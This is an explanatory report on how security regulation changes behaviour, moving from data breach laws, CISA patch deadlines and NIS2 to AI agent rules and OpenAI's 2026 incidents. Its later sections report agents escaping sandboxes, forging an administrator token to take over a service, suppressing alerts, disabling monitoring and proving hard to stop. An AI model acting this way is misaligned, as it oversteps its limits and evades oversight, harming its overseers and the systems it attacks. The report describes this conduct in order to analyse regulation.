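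### Breach notification and identity theft

California's data breach notification law took effect in July 2003, and another 44 states had similar laws by the end of 2009. Such laws could reduce identity theft because people who are warned of a breach can block their accounts, and firms that want to avoid sending warnings may protect their data better.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used identity theft reports that consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. They divided the period into half-years, which gave 800 observations for the 50 states, and estimated a form of difference-in-differences:

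ln(T) = β·LAW + controls + θ + λ + ε

T is the number of reports in one state in one half-year, and LAW is 1 once the state's law is in force. θ accounts for lasting differences between states, and λ for nationwide changes. The controls include unemployment, income and complaints about other kinds of fraud. β is the effect of the law, and ε is the unexplained variation. The published estimate is a 6.1% fall in identity theft. The estimate in an earlier version by Romanosky and colleagues was 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%.

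The published abstract describes the 6.1% as a fall in identity theft caused by data breaches, but the reports cover identity theft of every kind. If the laws affected only theft caused by breaches, and breaches caused 35% of all identity theft, the highest share the researchers cite, then that kind of theft fell by about 17%. Another survey they cite attributes only 12% of thefts to dealings with firms, though most victims in it didn't know the cause. If 12% is the right share, theft caused by breaches would have had to fall by about half, which is hard to believe. The laws probably reduced identity theft somewhat, but the true effect may be at the lower end of the range.

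The study also can't show whether firms or consumers caused the fall. In the earlier version, the fall appeared about a year after a law took effect and was no longer detectable after 18 months. Better security would normally have a longer effect. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that consumers may have been more careful for a while and then started ignoring the notices. But after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.

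### Did firms update their web servers?

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, measured how many months had passed since the release of the web server software version each company was using. Firms control this themselves, and old versions often have known security flaws. The data came from the Internet Archive, which has for years saved the software name and version that servers usually send back when someone visits a website.

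The study compared companies in California with those elsewhere, before and after California passed its law in September 2002. A company in Ohio with Californian customers also had to obey the law, so Murciano-Goroff compared businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, shops and nursing homes, and left out the neighbouring states. Among about 14,000 companies using Apache, then the most popular server software, the law made the software 0.33 months (ten days) newer, which is 1.7% of its average age of 19 months. Other ways of handling companies that hid their version number gave estimates of up to 2.7%.

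The study found no significant effect for Microsoft's server software, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because Microsoft's servers revealed only the major version and not whether a company had installed security updates.

Murciano-Goroff also reports a much larger effect, of up to 8%, for companies with more than 250 employees, but the figures behind this result are inconsistent. They imply that the law made software 0.49 months newer at smaller companies and 1.53 months newer at larger ones, but only 0.33 months newer on average across all companies. An average can't be lower than both of its parts, so at least one figure is probably wrong, and the result for large companies is best ignored.

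A difference of ten days has very little effect on security. In a separate analysis, Murciano-Goroff found that companies with older software were more likely to suffer a publicly reported hack. Even if the old software caused all the extra risk, making it 1.7% newer would reduce the odds of a hack by only about 0.3%. Server updates therefore can't explain much of the fall in identity theft, though firms may have improved their security in ways that can't be seen from their web servers.

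News of a flaw had a more visible effect than the law. In July 2002, the announcement of a security bug in Apache led so many companies to update that Murciano-Goroff started the comparison after it, to separate its effect from the law's.

### Why might disclosure have so little effect?

Disclosure laws rely mainly on firms' fear of losing customers. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested whether that fear was justified at Home Depot, a chain of home improvement stores that lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. Annoyed customers could leave most easily if there was a rival nearby, so they compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not. They found no significant fall in sales or visits over the following weeks. The sales figures were too variable to rule out a fall of as much as 16%, but a fall in visits of more than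 about 5% is unlikely. If other managers noticed how little Home Depot suffered, they had less reason to fear disclosing a breach of their own.

Studies that count breaches disagree about whether notification laws prevent them. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in their number or size. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found a significant decrease, and also found that firms subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and repair weaknesses in their IT controls. Romanosky and colleagues had avoided counting breaches because a disclosure law brings hidden ones into the statistics, which can make security seem to get worse. This would tend to hide an improvement, so the finding of no decrease is weaker. Firms could also reduce their reported breaches by not looking for them, but that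 wouldn't explain the new executives or the repairs.

The effect of a data breach notification law seems to depend a good deal on its provisions. Kesari (2024) separated provisions that earlier research had grouped together, and compared each adopting state with a weighted combination of other states. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, requiring firms to notify a state regulator reduced identity theft reports by about 10%. Requiring basic disclosure to consumers and giving consumers the right to sue each had only a small effect. Laws that made firms report even low-risk breaches increased identity theft reports by 4%, perhaps because people who receive too many warnings stop reading them.

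Regulators are harder to satisfy than customers. They can compare one firm's breach with hundreds of others and ask what the firm has done since, while a customer who receives a letter about a breach knows almost nothing about the firm's security.

### Deadlines for federal agencies

The US government has gone further with its own departments. In November 2021 CISA, its cyber security agency, issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which required federal civilian agencies to fix software flaws that attackers were known to be using. The first list had 290 flaws, according to NetSec.news' *CISA Issues Deadline to Federal Agencies to Patch Hundreds of Known Vulnerabilities*. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix a flaw, or six months if it had received its official identification number before 2021. jericho.blog's *CISA’s BOD 22-01* (2021) objected that this gave agencies more time to fix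 some flaws that attackers had been exploiting for years than to fix newer, less severe ones.

CISA encouraged everyone else to follow the same dates. This makes for a useful comparison, because a private company could read the same list but had no duty to act on it. Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), by a company that scans organisations' systems from outside, found that organisations fixed an average of 40% of listed flaws by the deadline. Agencies under the directive were 63% more likely to meet it. In a separate summary, Bitsight gives 56%. If other organisations met about 40% of the deadlines, agencies met roughly 62–65%, so they still missed more than a third. Agencies also fixed listed flaws 65% faster than other sectors did, according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*

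The gap is large, but Bitsight's comparison has no data from before the new directive. Agencies may already have been faster than companies, since an earlier directive covered flaws in their internet-facing systems. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021), a fact sheet on the new directive, refers to agencies' "improved remediation time" under the older rules. Even then, some of the improvement would be due to an earlier binding rule rather than to chance.

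The effect of CISA's list on organisations outside government is harder to judge. Half of listed flaws were fixed within 174 days, about 3.5 times faster than unlisted ones, according to The Record's *KEV list vulnerabilities patched significantly faster*. But CISA lists flaws because attackers are using them, and security staff would hurry to fix many of those anyway. Bitsight found that organisations fixed listed flaws 2.5 times faster when ransomware gangs were known to use them, even though both groups were on the list.

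Voluntary patching has also declined. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to figures from the telecoms company Verizon quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

CISA replaced the directive on 10 June 2026, partly because AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster. The new directive, BOD 26-04, bases the deadline for fixing a flaw on whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026) reports that agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws and must check whether an attacker got in before the repair. They must report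 their progress automatically through a central dashboard.

Deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA expects the extra work to be manageable because, at one agency it studied, only 1% of flaws needed fixing in three days and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new timetable, though CISA has already set very short deadlines in an emergency. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one on 27 October that was two days away.

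### The orders against Capital One

A regulator can also tell a single firm what to fix. In August 2020, a year after Capital One disclosed the theft of its customers' data, the OCC, which regulates national banks, fined the bank $80 million (OCC, 2020). Capital One had failed to assess the risks properly before moving major systems to the cloud, and was then slow to correct the problems.

The OCC's order required Capital One to have a compliance committee that reported every quarter on fixes to risk management, auditing and the board's accountability, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*. A separate Federal Reserve order required the bank's board to submit a written plan for improving risk management and controls on customer data, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

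The OCC lifted its order against Capital One on 31 August 2022 (Bank Slate, *Capital One freed from reg order tied to data breach*, 2022), just over two years after issuing it. It did so because the bank's safety and legal compliance no longer required the order. The Federal Reserve kept its own order for another ten months, according to Banking Dive.

The orders probably made Capital One finish its security improvements, but the bank may have begun them without being ordered to. It told reporters in 2020 that it had already invested "significant additional resources" in security since the breach (Bloomberg Law, *Capital One to Pay $80 Million Penalty Over Hack in OCC Accord*). It may have done so because of the breach, or because it expected the regulators to act. No similar bank suffered the same breach without an order, so there is no comparison that would separate the two explanations.

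Amazon and OpenAI decided for themselves when their voluntary reforms were finished. The main difference at Capital One was that it had to satisfy two regulators, one of which took almost three years. However, the public can't see the quarterly reports, so outsiders have to trust the regulators' judgement that the controls improved.

### Selling to the government

CISA's directives don't bind the companies that supply federal agencies, but agencies can apply them through contracts. According to Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), CISA told agencies to check whether the contractors who run their systems can meet the new deadlines. Contractors should therefore expect the deadlines to appear in future contracts, and cloud companies may adopt them early to keep government business.

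This could spread a rule quickly, because a cloud company might find it easier to update all its systems in three days than to keep a separate process for government customers. That effect is still only a forecast. Mondaq also calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic", and a contractor that can't meet them may sign anyway, hoping nobody checks whether it complies.

### Do firms comply only on paper?

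A compliance committee is the kind of change that Meyer and Rowan thought organisations adopt for show. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) examined how common this is in hospital security, studying more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. They distinguished symbolic adopters, which buy security products because someone requires it or because it looks good, from substantive adopters, which make security part of their daily work.

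Hospitals with more security products did not necessarily have fewer breaches. Symbolic adopters got little protection from the products, and substantive adopters benefited only after some time, according to Mendoza College of Business' *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*. Smaller, older and for-profit hospitals tended to be symbolic adopters. Healthcare IT Today's *What?* (2018) reports that teaching hospitals were the only group that routinely adopted security substantively.

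The researchers used a statistical model to divide hospitals into two groups with different patterns of breaches, then interpreted the groups from the kinds of hospital in each. They didn't visit hospitals to see whether anyone used the products. A small hospital in the symbolic group might therefore have taken security seriously but lacked the staff to run its software well. This should matter to regulators, because a fine wouldn't give such a hospital the staff it lacked, though it might help where the problem was indifference.

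University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018) reports a result that seems to contradict the rest: hospitals that adopted security measures only symbolically had fewer breaches, at least at first, than those that adopted them substantively. Emily Block, one of the researchers, compares the symbolic adopters to a homeowner who puts up an alarm company's sign but never turns on the alarm. The sign may deter some burglars. Teaching hospitals may also attract more attacks, or hospitals with better monitoring may discover more of their breaches. A regulator that judged hospitals by one year's breach count could therefore reward the wrong ones.

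Angst and colleagues' results suggest that inspectors will learn little by counting security products. It would be better to ask for evidence that the products are used, such as when staff last acted on an alert. The study did not test a law, so it doesn't measure how much legal compliance is for show.

### What has NIS2 changed in Europe?

The European Union's network security law, NIS2, requires organisations in important sectors such as energy, health and transport to manage their security risks and report incidents. It has affected budgets. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, surveyed 1,080 professionals, mostly at large organisations, for *NIS Investments 2025*. Regulatory compliance was the main reason for security spending at 70% of organisations, and 41% credited it with better risk management, according to ComplexDiscovery's *ENISA 2025 NIS Investments Report*.

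The effect on everyday security is less clear. Forsal's *Specjaliści ds. cyberbezpieczeństwa wciąż na wagę złota* reports that 28% of organisations in the same survey needed more than three months to fix critical flaws, and a third had not assessed their security in the past year. Among companies that manage other organisations' IT, the figures were 45% and 43%, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). A flaw in one of these companies can expose all its customers.

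ENISA also scores EU countries' own policies and practice, and in November 2026 they averaged 90 out of 100 for supply-chain security at the organisations the law covers. Yet 37% of the organisations surveyed called supply-chain risk the hardest part of NIS2 to put into practice. The two figures measure different things, but governments seem to have made more progress with the rules than organisations have in following them.

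CyberSmart, a security vendor, surveyed 670 executives in eight European countries, and only 16% said their firm complied fully with the NIS2 directive, according to InfoCom's *Τα οικονομικά εμπόδια καθυστερούν την εφαρμογή της οδηγίας NIS2* (2026). Another 11% didn't know what the law required, although it applied to them. Business partners had asked 42% to prove that they complied, and investors had asked 41%. Business partners and investors can thus press firms to comply before official inspectors arrive, much as DiMaggio and Powell's account of coercive pressure would predict.

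Finance is further ahead, which SC Media's *ENISA NIS360 2026 report shows uneven cybersecurity improvements across EU critical sectors* (2026) attributes to sustained enforcement, including under DORA, the EU's separate law on digital resilience in finance. But banks had strong commercial reasons to protect themselves long before DORA, so enforcement probably isn't the only reason.

None of these surveys can separate the effect of NIS2 from other changes at the same time. A better test may be possible, because countries were supposed to put the law into force by October 2024 and some did so much later. Poland's parliament passed its version more than a year after the deadline. Researchers could compare how quickly firms fixed flaws in countries that adopted the law early with those that adopted it late, much as Romanosky and colleagues compared American states.

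### Which features go with measured change?

Rules that name a particular action seem to produce that action. California's law didn't mention updating servers, and companies updated them ten days sooner. Many state laws exempted firms from notifying customers if the stolen data was encrypted, and a 2011 study by Miller and Tucker, as described by Murciano-Goroff, found that hospitals in those states encrypted more. But Kesari found less identity theft in states that closed loopholes in the exemption. Firms may do only what a rule rewards, so it matters a great deal whether the regulator has chosen the right action.

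A deadline helps by making failure visible. CISA can see whether an agency has fixed a listed flaw by the due date, but nobody can say on a given day whether a firm has "managed its risks". The federal directive combines a specific duty, a deadline and an outside check, and it is associated with the largest measured difference in behaviour. No study has tested these three features separately, though Kesari's result for state regulators is the best evidence that the outside check matters by itself.

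The evidence for penalties is weaker. Federal agencies faced no fines but acted faster than companies, and giving consumers the right to sue had little effect on identity theft. Many penalties were too small to show whether penalties work. Arizona and Arkansas capped theirs at $10,000, which would hardly change how much a firm should spend on security in Gordon and Loeb's model. Even Capital One's $80 million penalty came to about 75 cents for each person affected, and the bank later paid $190 million to settle a lawsuit by customers. A penalty probably matters most when a regulator has used it recently and can keep checking on the firm, as the OCC did every quarter.

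For AI agents, the easiest rules to enforce in this way would cover credentials and inventories. A regulator could require a company to cancel the keys of unregistered agents within three days, then test a sample of keys on the fourth day. An inspector would have much less to test if the rule required "appropriate human oversight" of agents.

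## What have new AI rules changed in the control of agents so far?

So far, the law has given most companies that use AI agents little reason to change how they control them. The EU's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI mainly require developers to assess and report risks. Neither sets a deadline for cancelling an agent's keys, which an inspector could test. The texts that deal with agents' permissions and approvals in detail are voluntary, and the EU's main duties for companies that use agents start in December 2027 at the earliest.

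| Text | Whom it binds | Position on 5 December 2026 | Permissions | Monitoring | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers | Applies; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No specific duty | Track and report serious incidents | None |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No specific duty | Monitor use; keep logs for six months | Human oversight, but rarely approval of single actions |
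| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | In force since January 2026 | None | Manage the risk of models evading oversight; report critical incidents | None |
| US bank supervision | Banks | Examiners ask questions; the OCC's April guidance on models leaves out agents | None specific to agents | None specific to agents | None specific to agents |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody | Voluntary since January 2026 | Limit tools and access | Log actions and set alerts | A person approves at set points |
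| Joint guidance from CISA and its partners | Nobody | Voluntary since May 2026 | Least privilege | Keep logs the agent can't edit | Designers or operators decide when a person must approve |

### The EU's rules for companies that use agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The legal duties that apply to an agent therefore depend on its purpose. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring or credit decisions and those that form part of regulated products such as medical devices.

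According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

- assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority;
- monitor it according to the developer's instructions;
- suspend it and alert the supplier and the authorities if it may present a serious risk;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

Nothing in this list limits what an agent can access, and a company can meet the oversight duty without having anyone approve individual actions. The article's only real approval rule applies to police who use biometric identification to search for a suspect. They need authorisation from a judge or similar authority within 48 hours. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the financial rules on internal governance that already bind them, so they may not have to change their monitoring. The Act's nearest equivalent of a kill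 switch is in a separate article, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can stop them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. The EU's reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It adopted the delay on 8 July 2026, three days before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, so the delay was not a response to that incident. The regulation also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough, only to take measures that support their learning.

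Many existing systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. The rules will apply to systems put into service before they start only if the design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Amazon similarly left its customers' existing storage unchanged when it changed the default for new buckets. The exemption may not last as long for agents, because developers often replace the underlying models, but a company could argue that a new model is an update, not a design change.

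The new rules require little today of the invented online shop from the start of this account. Its refund agent isn't high-risk, so the Act mainly requires that customers know they are dealing with an AI system. The Act wouldn't have required the shop to limit refunds per hour, give the agent its own login or remove its right to delete accounts. If the shop used another agent to screen job applicants, that agent would probably be high-risk. From December 2027, or later if the agent was already in use, the shop would then need a trained overseer and six months of logs.

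Companies also can't be certain which agents will count. The Commission published draft guidelines about this on 19 May 2026, but Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they are not strictly binding. An agent with general access to an office's email and files is especially hard to classify, because an employee could ask it to book a meeting and then to rank job applicants.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The paper recommends starting with a full inventory of everything the agent can do to other systems, and enforcing least privilege outside the model. These steps would turn a general legal duty into controls an inspector could test. However, this is one reading of the law, and no regulator has yet had the chance to apply it to a high-risk agent.

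Many companies would struggle to meet the duties if they applied now. Most organisations in the Aembit survey couldn't clearly tell agents' actions from employees', so even if they kept every log for six months, they might not know what their agents had done.

### The EU's rules for developers

The EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Developers whose models could cause large-scale harm have extra duties. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether it belongs in that group.

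Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. In the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code requires signatories to assess the risks of each model, choose suitable safeguards and monitor the model after release. It lists safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them, only as examples, so a signatory could choose others from the list instead, such as filtering a model's output.

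The code is more precise about incidents. Signatories must send the authorities a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cyber security breach. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so if the breach was serious enough to count, the report was due by 25 July. The EU could not yet have punished a late report, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

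The code also requires a developer to update its risk report on a model if it has good reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One example the code gives of such a reason is a near miss involving that model or a similar one. An event that harmed nobody can therefore force a developer to review its safeguards. The developer doesn't have to tighten them, since it may conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

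Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can inspect premises, order access to a system and make a company's promises legally binding, but only for the AI systems it supervises directly. A company that ignores its orders faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover, or about €1.4 million a day at most for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. Binding promises could work much like the orders against Capital One, because an outside body would decide whether the company had kept them.

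### California's frontier AI law

California's law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The framework must cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets round the controls meant to oversee it, which describes a good part of what went wrong at OpenAI in July.

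The law lets the developer choose its controls. It doesn't require a sandbox, a limit on permissions or human approval. But a developer must comply with whatever it publishes, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty. This gives companies a reason to promise little, or to use phrases such as "as appropriate" that make their promises hard to break.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, since three of its four categories require physical injury or catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in caused no harm of either kind.

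The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It excludes tests designed to produce such deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, and its agents used a forged administrator token to take over an internal service. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether this made a catastrophe more likely. If the incident did qualify, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it. The public can't check, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first annual summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated.

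The deployers whose agents deleted data or took down websites have no duties under SB 53 unless they also develop very large models. Amazon might qualify as a developer, but an outage in its shop would still not meet the law's definition of a critical incident.

### Financial regulators and voluntary guidance

US bank supervisors have asked about agents but have not written rules for them. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, went slightly further in its December 2025 annual oversight report. It suggested that firms consider how to limit agents' behaviour, track their actions and decide where a person should be involved. The report created no new requirements, but brokers' existing duty to supervise their business applies whatever tools they use.

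The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In January 2026 it asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. Neither step required anyone to restrict an agent. NIST's advice can matter a great deal later, once customers and government buyers write it into contracts.

Singapore's framework and the joint guidance from CISA and its partners are much closer to what an engineer needs than the laws are. They contain more detail, probably because governments can revise guidance quickly and don't need to prove that every company could follow it. Nobody has measured how many companies have followed either text.

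### Was OpenAI's legal framework new practice?

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both California's law and the EU code. It is the clearest available example of a developer's response to the new rules. OpenAI describes it as an account of its "current technical and organizational processes", which suggests that most of the content was not new.

A comparison with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 supports this. The two higher levels of cyber risk in the new document are worded almost identically to the framework's "high" and "critical" levels. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews safeguards before a release, also predates the law.

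| Part of the framework | New or old? | Effect on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Higher levels of cyber risk | Restates 2025 definitions | Helps decide when a model needs stronger safeguards |
| Levels for loss of control | Partly new, and mostly "exploratory" | Covers models that evade monitoring or shutdown |
| Sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections | Presented as existing practice | Limits what a model can reach |
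| Incident response plan | Start date not given; the duty to report to authorities is new | Sets who investigates and who must be told |
| Six-monthly checks of model reports, yearly review and public list of changes | Closely follows the new rules | No direct effect |

The parts of the framework that most clearly come from the law concern documents, reporting and responsibility. These may still be useful. For example, a public list of changes would let outsiders see if OpenAI weakened a promise. But the framework does not require human approval for any type of agent action, and it often leaves OpenAI a choice. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, and will hold a review after an incident "if needed".

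OpenAI's framework gives a serious incident as an example of a reason to update its report on a model but, unlike the EU code, doesn't mention near misses. Both lists are only examples, so the omission doesn't release OpenAI from the code. But it matters in practice because the company had several near misses between May and early July.

OpenAI stated in May that it ran models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning with limited outgoing connections. Agents got past the restriction and reached the public internet that same month and again in July. The framework also covers models OpenAI has released but only "in some cases" those it uses internally, and the July intrusion came mainly from an internal model.

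This case shows that a developer can publish the required framework while its staff run dangerous tests without the monitoring that would have caught the problem. It is one failure at one company, so it can't show that the new laws have no effect. OpenAI might have had weaker controls without them.

### The warning from New York's hiring law

New York City's hiring law is the best-measured example of an AI law that requires companies to publish information. Since July 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen applicants have had to get an independent bias audit of the tool, post a summary online and notify applicants. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for repeated violations.

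In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job applicant would. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. The duty applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer with no audit online might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool didn't count, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation is true. If half of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, about 9% of those complied, but the figure rises to about 46% if only a tenth used one.

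The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years. The department in charge had received only two complaints, and three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

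The EU's high-risk rules could run into the same difficulty. They depend heavily on a system's intended purpose, which its developer defines. A developer could describe an agent as a general office assistant and leave hiring out of its instructions, even though businesses will use it to sort job applications. The EU has larger fines and inspectors who can demand documents, so its companies have more to lose than New York's employers did. But an inspector still has to choose a company and request its documents. A regulator that relies on complaints will receive even fewer about agents than about hiring tools, because rejected applicants know that a decision was made, while few customers know which agents can read their records.

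### Bills, subpoenas and a lawsuit after July

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu said that AI companies had no legal duty to keep a way to shut down their own systems, Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reported. The bill would also require AI companies to report incidents to the government.

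The House "AI kill switch" proposal would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* puts the fines at up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

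Such an order would not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the breach until a week after it ended. The bill's requirement to build and maintain a stop system might have helped more, since OpenAI had trouble stopping its agent in September.

The Senate considered a different bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch but leave its use to the company. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass it by a procedure that any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul blocked it, asking whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that checks prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His objection has some merit because a sudden stop can also do harm, but a law could limit the requirement to the most powerful models, as Lieu and Moran's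 bill does.

Senate negotiators were also working on a broader draft. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the bill could replace California's reporting duties with stronger or weaker federal powers. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

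Officials with existing powers went further. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August for more details of the incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 24 August. OpenAI published its technical report two days later. A group of 31 members of Congress also asked for information, including the agents' logs. OpenAI answered on 2 September but withheld the logs, a decision Representative Greg Casar called "deeply concerning", according to Digital Trends.

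The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reported that California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. The state sued on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attorney general's office also alleges that the attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents. No court has yet tested these claims.

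The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so California could act against an AI developer without a rule written for agents. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the risky ones. If it wins, a court could make some of OpenAI's voluntary controls binding and decide when the company may drop them.

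OpenAI said California's suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight other states were already suing the company, but those cases concern harm to chatbot users and have little to do with agents' permissions.

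The suit may also lead developers to publish less about their failures, because Attorney General Rob Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. But California accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safety, so silence or vague reassurance carries a legal risk too.

### Did the incident or the legal pressure cause OpenAI's changes?

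OpenAI changed its controls during this period. The order of events rules out only a few of the possible explanations.

| Date in 2026 | Legal and political pressure | OpenAI's actions |
|---|---|---|
| 20–21 July | | Blocks the test, restricts network access and discloses its role |
| 23–25 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced | Stops using the main model involved |
| 2 August | EU gains power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models | |
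| August | Letter from 15 attorneys general; request from 31 members of Congress | Extends monitoring and sets 30-minute deadlines (18 August) |
| 24–26 August | Alabama subpoena | Publishes technical report |
| 2 September | Reply to Congress due to the August request | Tells Congress that automatic shutdown is in development |
| September | California investigation and subpoena; Senate debates | Second escape (20 September), followed by a pause in training |
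| 9 November | | Announces central stop system |
| 16–18 November | California sues | Announces safety reviews before each stage |

The emergency measures of 20 July came before any of the bills, letters or subpoenas, though OpenAI's lawyers could have guessed that officials would soon ask what the company had done.

The stop system has at least three possible causes. California's investigation and lawsuit did not start the work, because OpenAI was already developing automatic shutdown in August, a month after the Kill Switch bill appeared. But the state's actions, the bill, and the failure of an automatic stop during a real escape in September could each have made the project more urgent. The reviews announced on 18 November came two days after the lawsuit, too soon for the suit to have prompted them, but California had already been investigating for about two months.

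Researchers would normally look for similar companies that faced only security incidents or only new regulation, but there are hardly any. SB 53's main duties apply to only a handful of large developers. All of them heard about the July incident, and Anthropic had disclosed escapes of its own. The incident also led to legal pressure, so a developer with a comparable public failure and no official inquiry would be unusual.

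The content of a change is a better clue to its cause than its date. OpenAI's yearly framework review and public list of changes match duties in the law and would not have stopped an agent in July, so they probably exist because of the law. No law required two independent blocks on internet access or a stop within 35 seconds, and both address faults that the incidents exposed, which suggests that the incidents prompted them. Wider monitoring could have either cause, since it fixes a known weakness and helps a company report incidents on time.

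This method also has a limit, because a company that expects a judge to ask whether it was careless has a legal reason to repair the exact fault that caused the harm, even if no statute mentions that fault.

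## Do tighter controls last, do they work and what do they cost?

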